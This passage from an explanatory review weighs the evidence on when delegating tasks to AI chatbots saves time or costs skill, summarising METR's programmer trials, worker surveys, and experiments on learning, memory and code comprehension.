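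The remaining error would matter even less under the rules of the circle game, where the best choice depends on the ratio of the two scores. With these scores, the optimal indifference point is 7.3. The estimates people gave before the test also imply 7.3, and those they gave afterwards imply 7.0. On average, people who overestimated both scores by two or three points would have chosen almost perfectly. This calculation uses group averages and takes the unaided scores from other people, so it can't show how many individuals would have chosen well.

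The apparent conflict therefore comes mostly, but not entirely, from differences in what the researchers measured. People seem to overrate their unaided ability on the reasoning problems, whereas they underrate it on reminders and fractions. Using ChatGPT during the experiment can't have caused the overrating, since participants gave almost the same estimate before they started. Difficulty may partly explain why the errors differ between tasks. People guessed they would solve 58% of the reasoning problems alone, when others had solved 47%, and those who practised fractions without AI predicted about 50% and scored 65%. Guesses that stay near the middle will be too high for hard tasks and too low for easy ones. Difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Engeler and Gilbert's untrained players remembered about half of the special circles and still guessed about 15 percentage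 points too low.

Chatbot users can gauge their unaided ability by doing some tasks alone, but this takes time and gives only a rough estimate unless they do many. For students, explaining the material in their own words may be a quicker check. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested three ways of studying with a language model, with 85 participants. Perceived and actual understanding matched most closely when students wrote explanations for their future selves, though they also found this more demanding.

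## Trials and surveys outside the laboratory

People at work rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have little chance to find out how much time it saves them. Researchers, who have the same problem, can run trials that randomly assign which tasks people do with AI, or ask someone to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. The estimated savings are usually larger than those found in trials.

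### A trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each and included bug fixes, new features and other work the programmers wanted to do anyway.

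The programmers first listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they chose any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
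|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The range is wide, but it excludes the time savings that were forecast.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how much time AI would add or save. In the experiments on short tasks, people also expected a chatbot to save far more time than it did, though it still saved a little on average. The programmers expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down on average, so one who only wanted to finish sooner should usually have worked without it.

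Using the tools for many hours barely changed the programmers' minds. This is understandable because each programmer did each task only one way, either with AI or without it, so someone who finished a task in two hours with AI could only guess how long it would have taken without it.

Becker and colleagues also studied recordings of the programmers' screens. With AI allowed, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 of the 119 minutes, so even with a tool that answered instantly and never needed checking, the task would take about 104 minutes. The rest of the extra time must have gone elsewhere, such as to writing requests and to failed attempts. One programmer "wasted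 at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it by hand.

AI slowed the programmers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. One programmer who was new to a technique thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. This fits the difference between designers and product managers in the trial of Figma's tool.

Sixteen people are too few to establish much about such differences, including whether long experience with Cursor helps. The only programmer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with it was about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer then told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Adding his tasks reduced the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

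### Slower, but possibly easier

According to the cost-benefit model, allowing AI shouldn't have slowed anyone down. The programmers could ignore the tools, and anyone who cared only about time and knew the tools were slower would have ignored them. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led the programmers to use AI too much. Some programmers also said that being in an experiment made them use it more than they normally would.

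Another possibility is that the programmers accepted a delay to make the work easier. On a typical two-hour task, the delay was about 23 minutes. The trial didn't measure effort, and their comments were mixed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference.

After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues argue that misjudging its effect on their speed is unlikely to be the only reason. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. That belief would be a good reason to continue even if the work felt just as hard.

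### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. METR published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Negative numbers in the table mean that people finished faster with AI.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
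|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance. METR also thinks the figures probably understate how much AI helped, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

More programmers than before declined to take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by declining.

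A hypothetical programmer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Using AI for all ten cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of a trial, even a perfect trial of the other eight will show a saving of only 10%.

However, the programmers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. If expected savings were unrelated to real ones, withholding these tasks wouldn't distort the result. In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Expected savings therefore seem to have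 been somewhat related to real ones, though TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

TFD then made a rough guess at the full effect by assuming that half of the work was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable results in the data. This gave a time saving of 20%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The guess could still be far too low, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that programmers submitted. One programmer mentioned tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%, and was deliberately not submitting them.

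The refusals are also evidence about what people want. Suppose a programmer plans to do a task anyway and would earn $100 for doing it in the trial, with a 50% chance of having to work without AI. If they refuse, and not because of the paperwork, avoiding that task without AI must be worth more than $200 to them. Because they are giving up real money, the refusal shows a strong preference for using AI. It can't show whether the preference rests on accurate beliefs about time, since the programmers in the first trial would have had a reason to refuse too.

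METR had trouble measuring time as well. Some programmers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they didn't know how many minutes to report for each. Others did not finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the longest of these tasks, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a design that avoids some of these problems. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, making a program for training a language model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and counted only active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

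Participants in this pilot didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold tasks. But the pilot compares two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much time either one saves compared with working alone. Those savings may become harder to measure for any task that matters to people as fewer of them agree to work without AI.

### Asking people how much they save

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

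The two answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. In an example adapted from METR's, someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does everything else unaided. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so they can truthfully say they worked 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may not be worth much.

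This is a problem for any account that compares delegating a task with doing it oneself. Without AI, the person would have skipped the website, so the 116 hours "saved" are irrelevant to whether they chose well. That depends on whether having the website is worth four hours of their time.

METR gives several reasons for doubting the survey answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, although their work may also differ from other people's. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

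Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The programmers in the first trial, held at about that time, believed that AI made them about 1.3 times as fast, when they were actually slower. The two groups answered different questions, but the similarity of their estimates suggests that survey answers can match what people believed at the time even when those beliefs were wrong.

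Surveys of ordinary workplaces have found much smaller savings. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations in late 2023 and 2024. The average saving was about 3% of working time. Here, too, the workers guessed how long their work would have taken without a chatbot.

A 3% saving and a threefold speedup can both be true, because the first is measured across all of a person's work and the second may cover only part of it. Someone who does 4.5% of their work three times as fast saves 3% of their time. The Danish study also covered older tools, and most Danish office workers have fewer uses for a coding agent than METR's respondents do.

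Humlum and Vestergaard compared the survey with official records of pay and working hours and found no significant effect of chatbots on either. The workers may still have saved the time they reported. Someone who finishes a report 15 minutes early will usually start on something else instead of going home, so the recorded hours stay the same.

### Estimates from conversations and output

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to estimate how much time AI saves. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long the task would have taken a person without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that its help reduced the time by about 80%.

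A language model can estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. This method covers far more kinds of work than a trial can, and it doesn't rely on workers' memories. But it replaces the worker's guess with the model's, and the model has little information about the worker. A programmer with five years' experience of a project may need 20 minutes for a task that would take a newcomer 90.

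The conversations also leave out what happens after they end. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes of work. If the user spends 30 more minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 47%. In METR's first trial, every programmer reported having to modify the AI's code, so this extra time could be considerable.

Some field experiments count output instead of estimating time. Becker and colleagues cite one by Cui and colleagues in which programmers with AI produced 26% more. They object that AI can raise the count without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code or by leading people to submit their work in smaller pieces. In their own trial, AI tools made programmers slower, but when allowed to use AI, programmers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take. That difference could be due to chance, but a researcher who counted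 only lines of code might have reported a large gain.

### Tasks that take a person days

The programmers in the first trial used models that could do much less than current ones. METR measures models' abilities with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

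ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that plausible errors in the human times could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate of improvement hardly changes in the same analysis.

When a model takes on a task that would take a person days, the user's time goes mainly on explaining what they want and finding out whether they got it. If a failed attempt is useless and the user then has to do the whole task, delegating saves working time when

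*time to specify + time to check < chance of success × unaided time.*

Suppose a task would take a person 30 hours and the model has a 50% chance of success. Delegating then saves time on average only if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than 15 hours in total. A user who spends one hour on instructions and three on checking spends four hours if the model succeeds and 34 if it fails and the user has to do the task, for an average of 19 hours instead of 30. If checking took 14 hours, delegating would save nothing on average, even though the model could do half of such tasks correctly.

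The formula assumes that checking always reveals a failure. This is realistic for some software, where automatic tests can run in minutes and the user can ask for another attempt. The assumption is much less realistic for a research plan or a legal argument, where a reader may have to repeat much of the thinking to find the flaw.

Models also seem to do worse on this second kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

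Work that falls short of an employee's standard can still save time if correcting it is faster than starting again. Suppose the model in the example never fully succeeds but always produces a draft that can be corrected in ten hours. The user would spend 14 hours on the task, less than the 19 hours they would average with a model that succeeds completely half the time and otherwise produces nothing useful. Researchers therefore can't tell from success rates alone which tasks are worth delegating. They would also have to measure how long people take to check and correct the results.

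### The value of doing a task oneself

All of these studies treat the time a person spends on a task as a loss, which it isn't for some tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, managing money and coping with distress. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it.

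People wanted AI to do the entire task in only 15% of cases, and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support. People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the task wanted it to do less. These people stand to lose what Wheeler and colleagues call "experiential value", the value of taking part in an activity apart from its result.

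In the cost-benefit model, this value reduces the internal cost. Suppose planning a holiday takes three hours alone and half an hour with an agent. Someone who finds the planning tedious saves two and a half hours by delegating it. Someone who enjoys two of the three hours as much as anything else they would do with an evening loses only one hour by planning alone, so the agent saves them half an hour at most. Someone who enjoys all three hours that much is better off planning the holiday themselves.

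The survey suggests that this consideration has a real but fairly small effect. On the five-point scale of how much people wanted AI to do, going from no worry about fulfilment to extreme worry lowered the answer by about 0.3 points, after accounting for other factors, while going from no trust in the AI to complete trust raised it by about 1.9. But the question about worry may not capture everything people value. For example, someone may want to write to a grieving friend personally because they feel they owe it to the friend, even if they don't expect to find it exciting or fulfilling.

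Wheeler and colleagues also conclude that people want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some participants asked for this, including one who wanted an AI to find appointment times but get their approval before booking. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or control. The share of people who want the final say is probably higher, because the survey question was about how the AI should do the task, not who should make the final decision. Keeping the final say also takes time, since people have to read each booking before approving it.

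The tasks were hypothetical, and about 62% of the participants had a positive view of AI. The survey also didn't measure how much time people would give up to keep an activity for themselves, so its results can't be combined with the time savings in other studies. Enjoyment doesn't always count against delegation, either. A programmer from METR's first trial was torn about accepting an invitation to the second because, they wrote, "I really like using AI!"

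## Experiments on later costs and on changing the choice

Enjoyment is one reason to keep a task that a chatbot could do, and practice is another. Someone who hands over a task doesn't get better at it, and may get worse. The basic rule, to delegate when working unaided costs more than using the chatbot, therefore needs another term. A person should delegate when

*unaided cost > cost with the chatbot + value of the practice given up.*

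That value is roughly

*number of later tasks that need the skill × saving on each one from having practised.*

A later task needs the skill if the person will do it without the chatbot or will have to check the chatbot's output. The term is large for a student who will sit an exam without AI, and for a new lawyer who will spend years checking contracts a chatbot has drafted. It is close to zero for someone filling in a form they will never see again, or for a bookkeeper who has added up thousands of invoices and won't get any faster.

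Leaving the term out can lead to a long series of choices that each look right on their own. Suppose someone has to make the same kind of chart every month. By hand, the first takes 20 minutes and each later chart takes two minutes less than the one before, down to a minimum of four. With a chatbot, every chart takes ten minutes, including checking.

| Number of charts | All by hand | All with the chatbot |
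|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 min | 50 min |
| 12 | 120 min | 120 min |
| 50 | 272 min | 500 min |

Someone who counts only the current month's time will use the chatbot for all 50 charts, because without practice, making the next one by hand would always take 20 minutes. They lose nearly four hours in total. But making a single chart by hand is no better, since the practice is wasted if the chatbot makes the other 49. The right choice for one task depends on what the person plans to do with the rest and on how fast they expect to learn, which the basic rule didn't require them to estimate.

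### Performance after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens when AI help stops. In two of them, people practised fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. The third experiment followed the same design with reading questions. Participants could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly.

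| Unaided problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimated the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could use it to solve them. Along with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with the chatbot. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without help at the start. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

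The two measures also overlap, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Among the problems people attempted, the gaps were about 12, 4 and 7 points, so part of the lower scores came from giving up, not just wrong answers. Fixed pay doesn't explain why one group skipped more, because it made skipping a sensible way to finish early for both groups.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. If so, using a chatbot would make delegating the next task more attractive, which could help to explain the carryover in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The only direct evidence from a similar experiment is weak. Maier and colleagues asked people how much effort an unaided fractions test had taken. Those who had practised with a chatbot gave an average of 7.8 on a nine-point scale and those who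 had practised without one gave 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the later problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that had no chatbot. Ignoring it couldn't have improved their skills, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. By the same reasoning, some of those who asked for answers were probably worse, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

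### School mathematics

A longer trial found a similar loss among people who had a reason to learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised it, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and some had a version of GPT-4 that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

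| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. It might have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods, since it got only 51% of the practice problems right when asked for the answer. In that case, students should have done especially badly on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this for the chatbot's reasoning errors, which were much more common than its arithmetic errors. They conclude that students, whose most common message was "What is the answer?", mostly used the chatbot as a crutch.

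Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' final grades. If the two had equal weight, a student with the ordinary chatbot gained about 14 points in practice and lost about 5 in the exam, a net gain. Asking for answers may therefore have been a good choice for someone who cared only about that term's grades, though it was a bad one for someone who wanted to learn the mathematics.

The students don't seem to have made this trade knowingly. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less. Those with the hints thought they had done better than they would have otherwise, but they scored about the same as students who had practised with only books and notes. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, each student had worked in only one way and had nothing to compare it with. People can't weigh a loss they haven't noticed, so they may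 follow the cost-benefit rule and still leave out the practice term.

Bastani and colleagues also argue that people need a skill to check a tool that fails unpredictably. Half of their own chatbot's answers were wrong, and a student who couldn't solve the problems had little chance of telling which ones. This part of the practice term should shrink as chatbots make fewer errors.

### Understanding code one didn't write

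Programmers often have to repair a program months after writing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understand a program that a chatbot helped them write. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and one with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them. They didn't mention this task until the writing was over, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

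| Program | Time to write | Time spent looking for errors | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with a chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80% |
| Written by someone else | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

The chatbot saved ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds of searching. Each of the participants' own programs contained four errors, so they also missed about one more error for every three programs. If they had to search each program only once, using the chatbot would lose them time overall only if each additional missed error wasted more than about 28 minutes. An error that reaches customers can easily waste that much time, and someone who maintains a program for years will search it many times.

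Unlike Bastani and colleagues' students, some of these participants noticed the difference. Before the search, 12 of 33 said they understood their own program better than the chatbot's, 18 rated their understanding of the two equally, and three said they understood the chatbot's better. Participants who rated their understanding higher tended to search faster. One participant who had barely checked the chatbot's code explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

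The programs were small, and participants searched them soon after writing them. The chatbot ran on a fairly weak open model that never solved one of the three tasks at the first attempt in the researchers' own trials, so people had to get involved. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could leave users with less to do, and therefore less understanding, or could write code closer to what they expect. They also describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer fewer questions about their own code than students who had used a chatbot, which suggests that understanding falls as people hand over more of the work.

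### Memory when people expect a test

Forgetting something matters only if one needs it later, and people who know they will need it may act differently. Sandra Grinschgl and two colleagues tested this in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, with 172 people in each of three experiments. Participants copied arrangements of pictures from a window they had to keep reopening. Afterwards they tried to rebuild the arrangements from memory.

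In the last experiment, half of the participants could look as often as they liked. The other half had to copy one picture at a time, so they had almost nothing to remember. Within each half, some people knew about the memory test in advance.

| How people copied | Memory test | Pictures put in the right place, out of 12 | Time per arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | Surprise | 4.7 | 42.6 s |
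| As they liked | Expected | 5.2 | 45.4 s |
| One picture at a time | Surprise | 1.8 | 35.4 s |
| One picture at a time | Expected | 4.2 | 45.4 s |

Expecting the test more than doubled the score of people who copied one picture at a time. Those who expected it still recognised slightly fewer of the pictures than people who copied as they liked, but the remaining difference in placing them could be due to chance. People can learn while using an aid, but here they spent ten seconds longer on each arrangement, which used up the time that offloading had saved.

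People sometimes use the aid less when they know a test is coming. In the second experiment, those who knew about the test reopened the window less often and remembered more. In the third, those who could choose looked just as often whether or not they knew about the test.

This remedy may not work as well for skills. The students in Bastani and colleagues' study knew that an exam followed every practice session, yet those with the ordinary chatbot still did worse on it. A person can remember where a picture goes by looking at it for longer, but reading a solution more carefully is a poor substitute for working one out.

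### Evidence from older tools

People have had similar worries about earlier tools, often without good reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Two meta-analyses, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies of calculators, found that calculators improved students' skills. A third, by Benge and Scullin (2025), pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

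The calculator studies are good evidence that handing over one part of a task need not harm the rest. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, and may get more practice at deciding because the multiplication takes less time. A chatbot can make that decision too, so the comparison with calculators is closer when people ask it for hints. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on mathematics and found learning gains of 17% with ChatGPT's help and about 2% with no help.

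Benge and Scullin's result is harder to interpret because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern even if computers did not benefit the brain. "Technology use" also includes learning new programs and writing to friends, neither of which is delegation. The result is evidence against the idea that heavy device use generally leads to mental decline, but it is weak evidence about whether someone who delegates all their writing will still be able to write.

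Some of the evidence for harm from older tools is weak too. A well-known 2011 study reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Margondai and colleagues note that other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it.

### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of help, so their results can't be extrapolated to years of use. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, but those who worked alone had done 11 or 12 more problems by themselves. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect practice that the group that had help missed, rather than a skill it lost. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap would disappear after ten minutes of catching up or grow with every session.

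The time needed to relearn a skill limits how much the lost practice is worth. If a person could catch up in an hour, they should give up at most an hour to avoid falling behind, however badly they would do in a test today. The exception is a skill that someone might need without warning, with no time to relearn it. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less because it feared they would lose the skills they need when autopilot fails.

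The little evidence on longer use is observational. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who searched for growths in the bowel. After AI became a routine part of their work, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. If AI caused the decline, the doctors lost a skill they already had rather than failing to gain one. But the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and two related measures showed no significant decline. Another study found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years, but people with a failing sense of direction may also rely on navigation most.

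A better experiment would randomly assign people to practise with or without a chatbot for several months, test both groups weeks later, and then measure how long the weaker group takes to catch up. None of the experiments described here did all three.

### Feedback on one's own use of AI

If people delegate too much because they overlook the practice they lose, telling them about that loss should change their choices. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the fractions experiment that also measured participants' predictions of their own scores. The 704 participants did ten practice problems before the six test problems, and the chatbot gave answers only on request.

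The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One practised without AI, one had only the chatbot, and the other three had the chatbot with feedback, a points reward, or both. After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups received a short note that an AI model wrote about their own requests. It covered how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice. A bar below the note ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". In the reward groups, a right answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the answer.

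| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Having the chatbot did not significantly lower test scores. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because the plausible effects range from a ten-point loss to a five-point gain, which includes the six-point loss in their second experiment. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of those with only the chatbot ever asked for it, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' participants used theirs mainly for answers.

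The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Both results are borderline and count as significant only because the researchers had planned to test for an effect in one direction. A simpler analysis of each person's average gives stronger evidence that requests fell, but the improvement in test scores remains borderline.

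The size of that improvement is also a little surprising. The feedback reduced requests for answers by about five percentage points, or less than half a problem per person, and raised test scores by about as many points, or a third of a problem. It is hard to see how solving less than half a problem more on one's own could teach that much. The feedback may have helped in some other way, such as by making people think about the method, or its true effect on the test may be smaller. Even with feedback, people did no better than those who had practised without AI, so at most it made up for a loss that the experiment couldn't clearly detect.

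### Why the reward had so little effect

Maier and colleagues found no significant effect of the points on requests for answers (odds ratio 0.66) or on test scores (0.76). This looks like evidence against a cost-benefit account, which predicts that people respond to rewards. But payment reduced the reminder bias in earlier experiments, and stakes of ten cents made Marcoccia and colleagues' participants ask an AI less often.

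The simplest answer is that the points were worth nothing, since nobody could exchange them for money and everyone received the same pay. A cost-benefit account predicts that people respond to a reward only as much as they want it. Evidence that people ignored a reward they cared about would be a more serious problem for the account.

The experiment also doesn't show that the reward failed. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on requests runs from 0.31 to 1.40, so the reward could have reduced requests as much as the feedback did, or increased them. In the simpler analysis, the reward reduced requests by 3.3 percentage points and the feedback by 5.1, with widely overlapping margins of error. The results give little reason to think that feedback works better than rewards in general.

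The reward did cut the odds of asking the chatbot for any kind of help, by 61%, although Maier and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. People trying to maximise their points should have cut back less, since they lost no points by asking for guidance. Perhaps they took the scoring rule as a sign that they shouldn't use the chatbot, or found it easier to avoid the chatbot than to keep track of which requests lost points. The group with only the reward also found the work more tiring than the group with only the feedback, and did worst of all the groups in the test, though the reward's effect on scores could be due to chance.

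The odds that people would ask for an answer fell by about two thirds for each step up a five-point scale of confidence in their ability to do fractions. A cost-benefit account predicts this, because someone who expects to fail alone has more to gain by asking. Even under the reward, a person with less than a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem would earn more points by requesting the answer.

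It isn't clear that these participants were wrong to ask for answers. They were adults who received the same pay whatever they scored, and most of them probably had no plans to add fractions by hand again, so the practice term was close to zero for them. The experiment shows that feedback can reduce delegation, but not that the people who delegated less were better off.

### Whether the feedback corrected a belief

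Feedback could reduce delegation by correcting a false belief, as the training with reminders was meant to do, or by making people feel they ought to ask for less help. Only a corrected belief would help people choose well in other situations, including those where they should delegate more.

Maier and colleagues tried to avoid any hint of disapproval. They instructed the model that wrote the notes not to give praise, blame or advice, and warned it that participants might otherwise cut back just to please the researchers. But one of the examples they allowed included the words "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". Someone who reads that after a request, above a bar marked "Mostly the assistant", may well feel criticised.

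The pattern of use suggests that the feedback did more than discourage AI use in general. About two thirds of people used the chatbot at least once, with or without feedback, and requests for guidance hardly changed. The main difference was that people who had asked for one answer asked for the next one too in 70% of cases without feedback, compared with 56% with it. General disapproval of AI should also have reduced requests for guidance, as the reward may have done. But disapproval only of asking for answers would produce the same pattern as a corrected belief.

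There is no direct evidence that the feedback changed any belief. People who received it were no better at predicting their test scores, and their confidence was no more accurate a guide to which of their answers were right. The feedback might instead have corrected their beliefs about how much practice they were getting, but the researchers didn't ask about that. In the reminder experiments, by contrast, training sometimes corrected people's beliefs about their memory without changing what they did.

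An experiment could separate the explanations by telling half of the participants that no test will follow. If feedback works by informing people about lost practice, it should reduce requests for answers mainly among those who expect a test. If it works by making people feel guilty, it should reduce requests about equally in both groups.

### Hints, questions and delays

Other interventions change the chatbot instead of the user's beliefs. The best-tested example is the version that Bastani and colleagues designed to give hints, which removed almost all of the loss in exam scores. But teachers also had to write out solutions and common mistakes for every problem, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers. Maier and colleagues cite other studies in which withholding answers demotivated weaker students or users found ways around the restriction.

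In another experiment, Maier and two of the same colleagues had a chatbot ask questions to draw out people's own ideas on a creative task. The quality of the ideas did not drop and people felt the ideas were their own, but they found the work harder. This would be expected if the benefit comes from doing the thinking oneself.

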